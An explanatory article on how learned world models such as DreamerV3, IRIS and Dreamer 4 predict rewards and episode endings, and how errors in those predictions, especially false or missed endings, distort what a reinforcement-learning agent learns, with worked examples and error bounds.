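# How Learned World Models Predict Rewards and Episode Endings, and What Happens When They Are Wrong

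## What a world model has to predict

A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment responds to an agent's actions. The environment can be a video game, a robot's workspace or a shopping website, and the agent is the program that chooses the actions. Researchers build world models because real experience is slow and expensive to collect, and sometimes dangerous when robots are involved. Once a model can stand in for the environment, an agent can practise inside it for as many steps as the available computing power can support.

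A world model usually has to predict what the agent will observe next, how much reward it gets at each step, and whether the episode is over. The agent learns from rewards and from whether more are coming, so a realistic-looking simulation isn't enough to ensure that what it learns there carries over to the real environment. The reward is one number and the episode ending is a yes-or-no, both tiny outputs compared with a video frame, but the learning algorithm uses them to add up the agent's total reward.

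### Rewards, returns and values

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) uses a small game that illustrates the basic terms. The agent stands on a grid of squares and at each step either moves one square or stays put. It earns 50 points for reaching the top-right corner and 20 for reaching the bottom-left corner, and it loses 1 point for every move but nothing for staying put. The agent's square is the state, its choice to move or stay is the action, the points are the reward, and one run from a random starting square to the end is an episode.

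The agent tries to maximize the return, which is the sum of rewards over the episode with later rewards weighted less:

$$\text{return} = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

Here $r_1$ is the next reward, $r_2$ is the one after it, and so on. The discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1; in this game it is 0.99. An agent three moves from the big prize collects −1, −1 and then 49 (the prize minus 1 for the last move), for a return of about 46.0. The return from two moves away is about 47.5.

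Those two figures are consistent, since 46.0 is −1 plus 0.99 times 47.5. In general, the value of a state, meaning the return an agent can expect from there on, equals the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state. This relation is central to learning algorithms. Instead of waiting for an episode to finish, they take a reward or two and use their current estimate of the next state's value in place of all later rewards, which is called bootstrapping. The value after a true ending is zero by definition, so the algorithm must be told which steps are endings to avoid adding an estimate there.

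### The parts of DreamerV3

Most world models share a few parts, according to *World Models*, a survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026). One part compresses observations, and another predicts how the compressed state changes after an action. Many systems also predict reward and continuation, because an agent needs estimates of whether a simulated future is desirable and whether it has ended. DreamerV3 is a good example because it has all of these parts. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) ran it with one configuration on more than 150 tasks, including Minecraft, where it was the first algorithm to collect diamonds from scratch without human data.

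DreamerV3 summarizes the situation at time $t$ in a latent state, made up of numbers with no fixed human meaning. This state consists of a memory $h_t$, which carries information from earlier steps, and a set of discrete codes $z_t$ for the current moment.

| Part | Input | Output | What its training loss penalizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | memory $h_t$ and real frame $x_t$ | codes $z_t$ | codes that the dynamics could not have predicted (weight 0.1), and errors of the decoder and the two heads |
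| Latent dynamics | previous memory, codes and action | new memory $h_t$ and predicted codes $\hat z_t$ | predicted codes that differ from the encoder's (weight 1) |
| Image decoder | $h_t$, $z_t$ | reconstructed frame $\hat x_t$ | difference from the real frame |
| Reward head | $h_t$, $z_t$ | predicted reward $\hat r_t$ | probability placed on the wrong size of reward |
| Continuation head | $h_t$, $z_t$ | probability that the episode goes on | wrong answers to a yes-or-no question (logistic regression) |

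The last three rows make up what Hafner and colleagues call the prediction loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} = -\ln p(x_t \mid h_t, z_t) - \ln p(r_t \mid h_t, z_t) - \ln p(c_t \mid h_t, z_t)$$

Here $c_t$ is 1 if the episode continues and 0 if it ends. The encoder and dynamics losses both use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. One loss pulls the dynamics toward the encoder, and the other, ten times weaker, pulls the encoder toward the dynamics. Both stop applying when the divergence falls below a small threshold, so that the model does not make its codes easy to predict by removing information from them.

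The reward head assigns probabilities to a range of possible reward sizes, with exponentially growing gaps between them, and its prediction is the probability-weighted average. This allows the same head to predict rewards of 0.01 and rewards of 1,000. The three terms of the prediction loss have the same nominal weight, but the image term covers 12,288 numbers in the Minecraft setup (64 × 64 pixels in three colours), while the reward and episode-ending terms cover one number each.

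The model samples its latent state in one of two ways. During training on recorded play, the encoder samples the codes from $q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)$, using the real frame, which can correct the memory if it has drifted. When the model runs on its own, the dynamics sample the codes from $p(\hat z_t \mid h_t)$ and feed them into the next memory, with no frame to correct mistakes.

The reward and continuation heads train on corrected states, but the agent relies on their predictions for uncorrected ones. A predicted reward can therefore be wrong because the head makes a wrong prediction from an accurate latent state, or because the head works correctly but the state has drifted to a situation with a different reward. The predicted reward alone isn't enough to tell which error occurred.

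### Training in imagination

The field's word for running a world model without the real environment is imagination, and a sequence of steps generated this way is an imagined rollout. DreamerV3 repeats the following cycle:

1. The agent plays in the real environment and stores frames, actions, rewards and continuation flags in a replay buffer.
2. The world model trains on stretches of this recorded play, 16 sequences of 64 steps at a time.
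3. The encoder turns recorded frames into starting states for imagined rollouts.
4. From each start, a network called the actor picks an action, the dynamics produce the next latent state, and the two heads attach a reward and a continuation flag. This goes on for about 15 steps.
5. A second network, the critic, estimates the value of every imagined state. The algorithm then computes a target return for each state, working backwards from the last.
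6. The critic shifts its estimates toward the targets. The actor makes an action more likely if its target came out above the critic's estimate and less likely if it came out below. That difference is the advantage.

Minecraft runs at 20 steps per second in this setup, so a fifteen-step rollout covers less than a second of an episode that can last half an hour. Nearly everything the agent learns about the long run therefore has to come through the critic. Hafner and colleagues also train the critic on replayed trajectories with their recorded rewards, at a weight of 0.3. They added this for environments where rewards are hard to predict.

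The target in step 5 is

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma c_t\left[(1-\lambda)\,v_{t+1} + \lambda R_{t+1}\right], \qquad R_T = v_T$$

where $v$ is the critic's estimate, $T$ is the last step of the rollout, and $\lambda$ (0.95 in DreamerV3) sets how far to trust the rollout over the critic. (The preprint and Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, the version in *Nature*, print $v_t$ inside the bracket. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, has the value of the next state there, which is what the bootstrapping argument calls for.)

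Suppose a rollout in the grid game starts two moves from the big prize and the model predicts everything correctly. The second move has reward 49 and $c = 0$, so its target is 49. The first has reward −1 and $c = 1$. If the critic values the square next to the prize at 40, which is 9 too low, the first move's target is −1 + 0.99 × (0.05 × 40 + 0.95 × 49), or about 47.1, instead of the correct 47.5. With $\lambda$ this high, a bad critic estimate in the middle of a rollout has little effect on the targets as long as the rewards and endings are right.

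The predicted reward $r_t$ is added to the target, so any error in it changes that step's target by the full amount and also affects the targets of earlier steps through the $R_{t+1}$ term. The predicted continuation $c_t$ multiplies everything that comes later. When $c_t$ is 1, only the discount reduces those later terms, and when it is 0, the target is $r_t$ alone, however much reward the model predicts afterward. If the implementation uses the head's probability directly, values between 0 and 1 act as extra discounting.

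The term $c_t$ is easy to overlook. In the textbook, it appears only in the accompanying code, not in the equation itself. The discount in that code is "usually" $\gamma$ times one minus a flag called `done`.

The decoded image $\hat x_t$ does not appear in the target, and the actor and critic don't take it as input, since they work on $h_t$ and $z_t$. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) likewise describes DreamerV3's policy optimization as using latent trajectories, not pixels. Switching the decoder off during steps 3 to 6 would not change what the agent learns. Image prediction can still matter indirectly, because the decoder's loss shapes the latent state in step 2, though how much it matters is an empirical question. A garbled picture may also be a symptom of a latent state that has lost something important.

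Some systems plan with the model instead of training a policy in it. At each real step, they simulate candidate action sequences and score each one by its predicted rewards, which the training target also depends on. The score usually includes a value estimate for rewards after the last simulated step. The system then carries out the first action of the best sequence.

### Agents that act on generated images or text

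In other designs, errors in predicted observations do affect the policy directly. *Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models* (Micheli, Alonso and Fleuret, 2022) introduced IRIS, an Atari agent whose world model turns each frame into a short string of tokens and predicts the next string much as a language model predicts text. A decoder turns the tokens back into an image, which both the policy and the value network take as input. If the generated frame leaves out the ball, the policy can't react to it.

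IRIS uses reward and termination predictions the same way DreamerV3 does. Its transformer predicts both at every step, and a rollout stops early if the model predicts an ending. In the examples that Micheli and colleagues show, the model attaches a reward to breaking a brick in *Breakout* and ends the episode when the player misses the ball. Errors in these predictions can therefore still reach the agent, and the design adds a second way for errors to do so. *Diffusion for World Modeling* (2024) puts more emphasis on images. It trains an agent inside a diffusion model of Atari games, arguing that compact codes can lose visual details that matter for play.

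Text simulators resemble IRIS in this respect. In *Which World-Model Errors Matter for Training Language Agents?* (2026), a language agent trains over many turns in a simulated environment that also labels each attempt a success or failure. Any false statement in a simulated reply becomes part of the agent's context, and a wrong label makes its reward wrong.

### Endings and time limits

An algorithm that bootstraps has to distinguish between two kinds of episode ending. *Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a standard programming interface for reinforcement-learning environments, defines termination as an ending that depends on the state the agent has reached, typically success or failure. Truncation is a cut-off imposed from outside, such as a time limit. In the DreamerV3 experiments, a Minecraft episode ends when the player dies or after 36,000 steps. Death is a termination, and no reward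 follows it, whereas a player stopped by the time limit would otherwise have gone on collecting reward.

Even a real environment can end an episode at the wrong time. Hafner and colleagues removed a rule from the Minecraft environment they started with that ended the episode as soon as the player broke a block of diamond ore. Under that rule, many successful episodes ended just before the reward, because the player sometimes still had to pick up the diamond.

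Pardo and colleagues call it a common mistake to treat time limits as if they were terminations. The correct one-step target is

$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{at a termination} \\ r + \gamma\, v(s') & \text{otherwise, including at a time limit} \end{cases}$$

where $s'$ is the state the agent has just reached. An algorithm that uses the first line at time limits receives contradictory lessons about the same state: sometimes a future follows it and sometimes, for no visible reason, none does. It settles on an average of the two.

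Pardo and colleagues' version of the grid game cuts every episode off after three steps. With random play, a learner that records the cut-off as an ending can bootstrap from the next state only two times in three. Their formula then gives a value of about 31.3 instead of 47.5 for a square two moves from the 50-point prize, and 19.7 instead of 46.0 for a square three moves away. The value falls so quickly with distance that the agent heads for whichever corner is closer. When Pardo and colleagues bootstrapped at the cut-off instead, the agent learned to go for the 50-point prize from every square, although no training episode lasted longer than three steps.

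The same repair worked on harder tasks. With it, an agent trained on 200-step episodes of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps. In another grid task, the repair removed most of the harm caused by a large replay buffer, where old records become inconsistent with new ones because time-outs fall in different places as the agent's behaviour changes. DreamerV3's imagined rollouts are also truncated episodes, since they stop after about 15 steps for reasons unrelated to the task, and the rule $R_T = v_T$ applies the same repair to them.

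If a world model's training data mistakenly marks time-outs as endings, the continuation head learns to predict them. It usually has no input showing how much time has passed, and the frames before a time-out look like any others, so about the best it can do is assign a small chance of ending to ordinary states. With DreamerV3's discount factor of 0.997, even one such ending per 1,000 steps would shorten the agent's effective horizon from about 333 steps to about 250.

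Sometimes the deadline is part of the task. Pardo and colleagues give the example of a jump that earns the agent 1 point but lands it in a trap, where it loses 1 point on every later step. The best plan is to wait and jump at the last moment, which no agent can learn without knowing how much time is left. Pardo and colleagues therefore include the remaining time in the agent's input and treat the deadline as a true ending.

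Current software makes it easier to keep termination and truncation separate. *Jaxnasium* (2026), a library of environments and algorithms, returns a flag for each, as Gymnasium does, and saves the last observation of each finished episode. The saved observation is needed because environments in such libraries reset automatically. The observation returned after a truncation already belongs to the next episode, so a learner that bootstrapped from it would use the value of the wrong state.

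### Adding rewards and endings to a video generator

Many of the largest models called world models output only video. Cohen, Nabati and colleagues (2026) note in *Horizon Imagination* that agent training is a stated motivation for large diffusion systems such as Genie 3, Cosmos and Oasis, but that this work stops at video generation and does not address control. Training an agent in such a model requires adding a reward predictor and, if the task has endings, a termination predictor.

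Cohen and colleagues built their own system with this division from the start. A large diffusion model generates the future observations in compressed form. A small separate network then processes the finished sequence and outputs a reward and a termination signal for each step. This network has a compact image-feature extractor, a recurrent layer and two output layers. They train the reward output with squared error, after a transformation that shrinks large values, and the termination output with cross-entropy, the usual classification loss.

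They predict reward and termination separately from the dynamics because they regard the dynamics as a general module that others can scale up and train in advance, and the other two as specific to the task. A new task should then require only a new small predictor. Predicting rewards took only about 5 milliseconds of a policy-training step that lasted more than a second.

The split also has a drawback. In DreamerV3, the reward and continuation losses help shape the latent state, so it is more likely to keep the information those two heads need. In *Horizon Imagination*, the generator trains on its own loss, so errors in reward prediction don't affect its training. The small network also learns from clean recordings of real play but then has to make predictions from generated sequences, much like DreamerV3's heads.

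Dreamer 4, the successor to DreamerV3, falls between the two designs. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) first trained a video model on Minecraft recordings, then added a reward head and fine-tuned the whole model on event annotations, such as a player obtaining an item. The return target is the one given above, with $c_t$ marking the states that are not endings. The method section describes heads for actions, rewards and values, but none that predicts $c_t$.

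In robotics, a single added network sometimes predicts both the reward and the end of the episode. *Dream to Remember* (2026) adds a success classifier to a frozen world model. The classifier's prediction at each imagined step serves as the reward, and the rollout ends once its confidence passes 0.90. This keeps rollouts short and stops the policy from collecting reward for a task it has already finished. It also means that reward and ending cannot fail independently, because a confident false success gives the agent reward and ends the episode in the same step. With a second world model, which was not accurate enough to optimize a policy in, the researchers trained no reward model and ran rollouts to a fixed length.

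## How a wrong reward or a wrong ending changes what is learned

Suppose the model predicts a reward $\hat r$ and a continuation flag $\hat c$ for an imagined step. If the true values are $r$ and $c$, and the critic correctly values the next state at $v'$, the error in the one-step target is

$$(\hat r - r) + \gamma\,(\hat c - c)\,v'$$

With γ = 0.99 and a next state valued at 100 points, one wrong prediction of whether the episode ends shifts the learning target as much as a 99-point reward error would.

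### False endings shorten the horizon

Take an agent that earns 1 point per step in an episode that never ends. Its value satisfies $V = 1 + 0.99V$, so $V = 100$. If the reward head predicts 1.01 instead of 1, the value comes out at 101. Now suppose the rewards are right, but the continuation head gives every step a 1% chance of being the last. Then

$$V = 1 + 0.99 \times 0.99 \times V, \qquad V = \frac{1}{1 - 0.9801} \approx 50.3$$

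Both errors look like 1%, but the reward error moves the value by 1 point and the false endings remove about 50.

A false-ending probability $p$ per step turns the discount factor γ into γ(1 − p). As *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (2022) points out, discounting by 0.99 is mathematically the same as having a 99% chance of staying alive at each step, so a predicted chance of ending acts as extra discounting, which can vary from state to state.

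| False-ending probability per step | Value at γ = 0.9 | Value at γ = 0.99 | Value at γ = 0.997 (DreamerV3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 333 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 91 | 250 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 77 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.7 |

The damage becomes serious once $p$ is about as large as 1 − γ, so an agent that plans far ahead needs a much more accurate continuation head than one that plans only a short way ahead.

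A lower value does no harm by itself, because the agent only needs to know which action is better. Hafner and colleagues divide DreamerV3's returns by their spread whenever that spread exceeds 1, so a reward head that overestimates every reward by 1% would barely change what the actor learns. False endings can change which action looks better, because they reduce the value of distant rewards most. Suppose the agent can get 20 points in five steps or 50 points in sixty. At γ = 0.99, the nearer reward is worth 19.0 and the farther one 27.4. With a 1% chance of a false ending at each step, they are worth 18.1 and 15.0, and the agent learns to take the nearer one.

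Tasks that give a reward only at the end are especially vulnerable to falsely predicted endings. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) notes that with no discounting and a single reward of 1 for success, the value of a state is the probability of eventually succeeding. If success is 100 steps away and the model wrongly predicts a 1% chance of ending at each of the 99 steps before it, a plan that always works appears to work 37% of the time.

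A shorter horizon can also help. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) discusses a 2015 result by Jiang and colleagues that when a model is learned from limited data, planning with a lower discount factor than the real one can give a better policy, because the planner relies less on the model's long-range predictions. Intermediate discount factors worked best, and the best one rose as the model got more data. So a small, uniform rate of false endings might help when the model is poor. But false endings that cluster in particular states steer the agent away from those states, whether or not the model is otherwise inaccurate there.

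### When an early ending looks good

A model that misses episode endings overestimates values. Suppose an agent can drive carefully for 1 point per step with no risk, or drive fast for 1.5 points per step with a 2% chance at each step of a crash that ends the episode. With a discount factor of 0.99, careful driving is worth 100 and fast driving is worth 1.5/(1 − 0.99 × 0.98), or about 50. If the model predicts only half of the crashes, it values fast driving at about 75, which is far too high but still below the value of careful driving. If it misses three quarters of the crashes, it values fast driving at just over 100, and an agent trained in the model learns to drive fast.

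In all these examples, the total future reward is positive. If each step instead gives a reward of −1, an endless episode is worth −100. A 1% false-ending rate raises the estimate to about −50, which makes the situation look better than it is.

Whether a false ending looks good or bad depends on the value of the future it cuts off, which can differ in sign from the reward per step. In the grid game from the previous section, each move loses a point, but a square two moves from the big prize is worth 47.5, so a false ending there still looks bad. Now suppose the goal is 20 moves away and gives no reward, so reaching it only stops the penalties. Walking there is worth −18.2. If the model wrongly ends the episode after some useless first move, that move appears to be worth −1, so the agent learns to make it.

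| | Future worth more than zero | Future worth less than zero |
|---|---|---|
| False ending | The state looks too bad, and the agent avoids it | The state looks too good, and the agent seeks it out |
| Missed ending | The state looks too good, and the agent walks into danger | The state looks too bad, and the agent has less reason to finish |

As an example of the bottom right cell, suppose the goal is five moves away. Going there is worth −4.9, but under a model that never ends the episode at the goal, every route has a value of −100, including the one that reaches the goal. The agent therefore has no reason to prefer that route.

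The same problem arises in imitation learning, even without a world model. Imitation learning algorithms learn a reward function from expert demonstrations, and the usual implementation gives zero reward after an ending. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, analysed a task with three states in which the expert goes from the first to the second and then to the goal. One common reward formula can never go negative. With γ = 0.99, they derive rewards of 0.3 for the first move, 0.477 for the last and about zero for going back. The expert's route then earns about 0.77, while returning once to the first state before finishing earns about 1.06, so the agent does better by looping than by going straight to the goal. Another common formula is always negative, which encourages the agent to end the episode early. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation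 Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls these two effects survival bias and termination bias.

Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020), in *DERAIL*, turned this into a pair of test tasks. The agent can alternate between two states until time runs out or move to a third state that ends the episode. Every reward is +1 in one version and −1 in the other. Two implementations of the imitation algorithm GAIL matched the expert when rewards were positive and did worse than random play when they were negative. A third implementation succeeded with negative rewards and failed with positive ones. All three were faulty, but each would have looked correct if tested only on the task it passed. An agent trained in a world model with wrong endings can likewise score well if the error happens to push it toward behavior the task rewards.

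Zero is the right value after a true ending, but *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) argues that it isn't neutral, because it is low where all rewards are positive and high where all are negative. A reward head that adds 0.05 to every step of an endless task raises all values equally, so the best action doesn't change. But if the agent can influence when the episode ends, the same error becomes a bonus for staying alive, because the value after the ending stays at zero.

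### Bounds on the damage

The standard general bound on the damage from model errors is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh proved in 2002. It bounds the difference between a policy's value in the model and in the real environment, given the largest error the model makes in any one step. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls reward error "not severe" compared with transition error, because the effect of transition error grows with the square of the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ). *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) finds the same pattern for an undiscounted rollout of $H$ steps, where reward error accumulates in proportion to $H$ and transition error in proportion to at most $H^2$.

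This counts against the idea that reward errors matter most. However, the comparison groups wrong endings with transition errors, because this framework treats an ending as a transition to a state where the agent stays forever and receives no reward.

False endings turn out to be the worst kind of transition error. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, proved the smallest bound that always holds for rewards between 0 and 1:

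$$|V - \hat V| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-u}{1-\gamma(1-q)}$$

Here $u$ is the largest reward error and $q$ is the largest share of probability that the model can assign to the wrong next state. Lobel and Parr built the example from the start of this section to show that no smaller bound is possible. Its environment gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, but the model sometimes jumps to a dead state that gives no reward. With $u = 0$ and $q = 0.01$, the bound is 100 − 50.3, or 49.7.

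The original lemma gives 99 for the same case, and 198 if the model misplaces 2%, although no value in this environment can exceed 100. Its proof in effect lets the model misplace another 1% at every step without limit, even though an imagined agent that has already died by mistake can't die again. Lobel and Parr also show that a policy trained to be the best in the model falls short of the truly best policy by at most twice the bound.

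Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, derived a bound with separate terms for a learned reward model and learned dynamics. Their Lemma 1 is

$$|J(\pi,\mathcal M) - J(\pi,\hat{\mathcal M})| \le \frac{\varepsilon_{\text{rew}} + D\,\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}}{1-\gamma}, \qquad D = \frac{\kappa L_r}{1-\kappa L_f}, \qquad \kappa = \gamma(1+L_\pi)$$

The symbols have these meanings:

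- $\pi$ is the policy, $\mathcal M$ is the real environment and $\hat{\mathcal M}$ is the learned model. $J$ is the discounted return of the policy in one or the other.
- $\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}$ is the largest difference between predicted and true reward over all states and actions.
- $\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}$ is the largest distance between the predicted and the true next state.
- $L_f$, $L_r$ and $L_\pi$ are Lipschitz constants, which cap how fast an output can change as its input changes. $L_f$ applies to the next state, $L_r$ to the reward and $L_\pi$ to the policy's action.
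- $D$ is the weight of a dynamics error relative to a reward error, and $\kappa$ is shorthand for a product that appears in it twice.

The lemma requires deterministic dynamics and $\kappa L_f < 1$. If γ = 0.9, $L_f = L_r = 1$ and $L_\pi = 0$, then $\kappa = 0.9$ and $D = 0.9/0.1 = 9$. The bound then multiplies the reward error by 1/0.1 = 10 and the dynamics error by 9/0.1 = 90. If both errors are 0.01, the returns differ by at most 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.

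The larger coefficient in the bound is on the dynamics error, but the two coefficients can't be compared directly, because reward error is measured in points of reward and dynamics error is a distance between states. The bound therefore does not show that reward errors dominate. The example is also restrictive, since $L_\pi = 0$ means that the policy takes the same action in every state. With these numbers, the lemma stops applying once $L_\pi$ reaches about 0.11.

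The lemma has no term for termination error either, because both returns are sums over endless episodes with the same discount factor. Modeling endings as jumps to a dead state wouldn't fit the lemma well, because one of two almost identical states can lead to a fall and the other not, which makes $L_f$ enormous. Many of the rewards that matter in practice also change abruptly. For example, a success reward that goes from 0 to 1 within a distance of 0.01 needs an $L_r$ of at least 100, which raises the coefficient from 90 to 9,000.

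Timor and colleagues checked the bound on 525 small test problems, and it held in every one. It was usually much larger than the measured gap, by a median factor of 29 on linear systems with quadratic rewards and 286 on synthetic environments with smooth rewards. In a few cases, though, the measured gap came within 0.1% of the bound.

Bounds of this type don't determine which errors change the agent's choice. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) constructs a two-step task in which an arbitrarily small transition error makes the worse action look better. If the prize is 1 point and the error parameter is 0.02, the action that is truly worse by 0.01 looks better by 0.01, though choosing it loses only 0.01 points. More usefully, the task also has a third action that beats the default by half a point in every world consistent with the data, so the model is reliable for that comparison even though it is useless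 for the first.

### Noise and bias

For a policy that learns from many rollouts, whether the reward is wrong in the same way each time often matters more than how large the error is.

Timor and colleagues analysed REINFORCE, the classic policy-gradient method and the one that DreamerV3's actor builds on. It runs the policy and adjusts its parameters to make actions more likely in proportion to the return that followed. Suppose every observed reward equals the true reward plus independent noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The average update then still points exactly where it would without noise. The only cost is extra variance, of at most

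$$\frac{\sigma^2 H W^2}{K(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $H$ is the length of a rollout, $K$ is the number of rollouts and $W^2$ measures how strongly single actions affect the update. Doubling the number of rollouts halves the bound.

Now suppose the reward has a systematic error $b(s,a)$ that depends on the state and action. Let $B$ be the discounted sum of this error that the current policy collects on average. The expected squared error of the update is

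$$\frac{\text{variance of one rollout's update}}{K} + \lVert\nabla B\rVert^2$$

More rollouts shrink only the left-hand term. The gradient $\nabla B$ points toward policies that collect more of the error, and the agent follows it just as it follows the gradient of the real reward.

The reward head of a world model mostly falls under the unfavourable case, because it is a fixed function between training updates. If it predicts 0.8 for a situation whose true reward is 1, it will predict 0.8 on every visit until the next update. Its errors may cancel out across a test set and still act as a bias in every state. A head trained with squared error on rare rewards is biased in this way toward predicting zero. The noise result applies better to human annotators, or to a judge that gives a new random verdict each time.

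For endings and success labels the favourable case barely exists. A yes-or-no signal can only err in one direction when the truth is certain. In a state where the episode always goes on, the flag should be 1, and any random mistake lowers its average. Flipping 1% of such flags at random therefore has the same effect on the average target as a continuation head that consistently predicts 0.99. (An algorithm that scores each attempt against a group of others, like the one in the web-shop experiments below, also spreads one wrong label over the whole group.)

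Noise in predicted endings causes an additional problem for planners that cut a rollout off as soon as the predicted chance of an ending passes one half. A change from 0.49 to 0.51 can then switch a plan's value from 100 to 1. *Hierarchical World Models as Visual Whole-Body Humanoid Controllers* (2024) describes high-variance value estimates of this kind in a planner for a simulated humanoid, whose episodes end when anything but a foot touches the floor. Its planner instead keeps a running weight based on the predicted termination probabilities, which fades the rollout out gradually. *SAFER* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does much the same for a simulated car, multiplying each future reward by the product of the continuation probabilities up to that point. This weighting removes the variance caused by the cutoff but leaves the bias caused by false endings. In *SAFER*'s 16-step rollouts,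 a false-ending chance of 1% per step still takes about 15% off the value at the end of every rollout.

### The best-looking plan

Even random errors become bias when an algorithm picks the option with the highest score. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. Suppose a model scores ten equally good plans, each with independent normal noise of mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each score is correct on average, but the highest of the ten is expected to be about 1.5 too high. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) gives the general rule that the winner is overrated by the standard deviation of the noise times the expected maximum of $N$ standard normal draws, where $N$ is the number of options. That expected maximum is 0.85 for three options.

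Overrating the winner does no harm if the plans really are equally good. The harm comes from choosing the wrong one. Let $J$ be the model's score, $J^*$ the true score and $e = J - J^*$ the error. The planner picks $\hat a$ although $a^*$ is truly best, which means that $J(\hat a) \ge J(a^*)$. Rearranging gives

$$J^*(a^*) - J^*(\hat a) \le e(\hat a) - e(a^*)$$

The left side is the regret, the true return lost by choosing this plan instead of the best one. Qu and colleagues conclude that the bound on the regret depends only on the model's errors on the chosen plan and the best plan. They also conclude that if the model has no bias on any fixed plan, the average of $e(a^*)$ is zero, so the planner overrates its choice on average by at least the average regret.

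Clear differences between the options weaken the effect. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to *The Optimizer's Curse*, give figures for three options. When the true values are one standard deviation of noise apart, the choice is right 73% of the time and the overestimate averages 0.54. At three standard deviations the figures are 98% and 0.07. (The original article had put the overestimate at 0.22 and zero, because of a mistake in the simulation.)

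Comparing more candidates makes the problem worse. SAFER compares 135 action sequences in each round of planning. The factor would be about 2.6 if their errors were independent, but it should be lower because similar sequences share much of their error and the planner executes a weighted average of the 16 best sequences instead of the single best. Averaging several predictors also helps, but only against errors they don't share. Arbuzov calculates that twelve judges whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent judges would. Several reward heads trained on the same recordings may well have similarly correlated errors.

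By selecting high-scoring plans, the planner also determines which ending errors the agent acts on. When future rewards are positive, a false ending lowers a plan's score and the planner rejects it, so the agent may lose an opportunity but doesn't act on the error. A missed ending raises the score, and among many candidates the planner tends to pick one whose crash the model failed to predict. When each step has a negative reward, it picks plans with false endings instead. A collision affects a plan's predicted return only through the reward of a single imagined step. To guard against missed collisions, Qu and colleagues therefore train a separate collision predictor and subtract up to 50 points from the plan's score, depending on the predicted risk.

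Training a policy in a world model involves the same kind of selection, spread over many small updates. The remedy is real experience with the actions the agent has come to prefer. An agent gets that experience automatically if it alternates between imagination and real play, but not if it trains only on old recordings.

### Splitting a data budget

Real data costs money, and reward labels can cost more than recordings of what happened, for example when a person has to judge each robot attempt. Timor and colleagues use their bound to work out how to divide a fixed budget. They assume that each error falls as a power of the amount of data, so that $\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}$ is proportional to $N_{\text{dyn}}^{-\alpha}$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}$ to $N_{\text{rew}}^{-\beta}$. The split that minimizes the bound satisfies

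$$\frac{N_{\text{dyn}}}{N_{\text{rew}}} = D\cdot\frac{\alpha\,c_{\text{rew}}\,\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}}{\beta\,c_{\text{dyn}}\,\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}}$$

where $N_{\text{dyn}}$ and $N_{\text{rew}}$ count transitions and reward labels, $c_{\text{dyn}}$ and $c_{\text{rew}}$ are the costs per sample, $D$ is the weight from Lemma 1, and the errors are those left at the best split. At that point, another dollar reduces the bound equally whichever kind of data it buys.

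The exponents come from networks trained on 2,000 to 200,000 samples from a synthetic environment with a 12-dimensional state. The fit gave α = 0.11 for the dynamics error and β = 0.96 for the reward error, so ten times more data cut the reward error about ninefold but the dynamics error by only about a fifth. With the constants from the worked example and equal prices for reward labels and transitions, these exponents give roughly 11,500 labels for every 100,000 transitions. Most of the money should go to the dynamics because the reward model learns so much faster.

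That figure is only an illustration. The reward in this environment was about as easy to predict as rewards get, because it was a smooth function that gave some reward at every step. The formula is also imprecise because it is derived from a loose bound. On 30 linear test problems, it overestimated the best ratio of transitions to labels by a median factor of almost 2,000. When Timor and colleagues replaced the Lipschitz constants with the measured sensitivity of the return to each error, predictions came within about 5% on nonlinear test cases, but measuring that sensitivity may be impractical for a large model. The formula's numbers are less trustworthy than its qualitative result that cheaper labels and shorter horizons both favour buying more reward labels.

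A related choice is whether to buy a few careful labels or many cheap ones. When the label noise has zero mean, the best price per rollout minimizes price times noise variance. If doubling the price halves the variance, as averaging labels from two independent annotators does, the choice makes no difference. If some noise remains at any price, the cheapest labels are best. This does not apply to cheap labels that are consistently wrong in one direction, because collecting more of them does not remove the bias.

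The rule doesn't cover endings, for which data is scarcest. An episode ends at most once, so 100,000 transitions from 500-step episodes contain about 200 endings. For Atari games, *Normalizing Flows are Capable World Models* (2026) gives each recorded ending 1,000 times the normal weight in training. This stops the predictor from ignoring endings, but it also inflates the predicted probabilities. For a state with a true ending chance of 0.1%, the weighted loss is lowest at a prediction of about 50%. With γ = 0.99 and 1 point per step, using that prediction directly would reduce a value of 91 to 2. The researchers therefore calibrate the probabilities on separate episodes before any policy trains on them.

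## Tasks where survival is the reward: VizDoom and simulated walking robots

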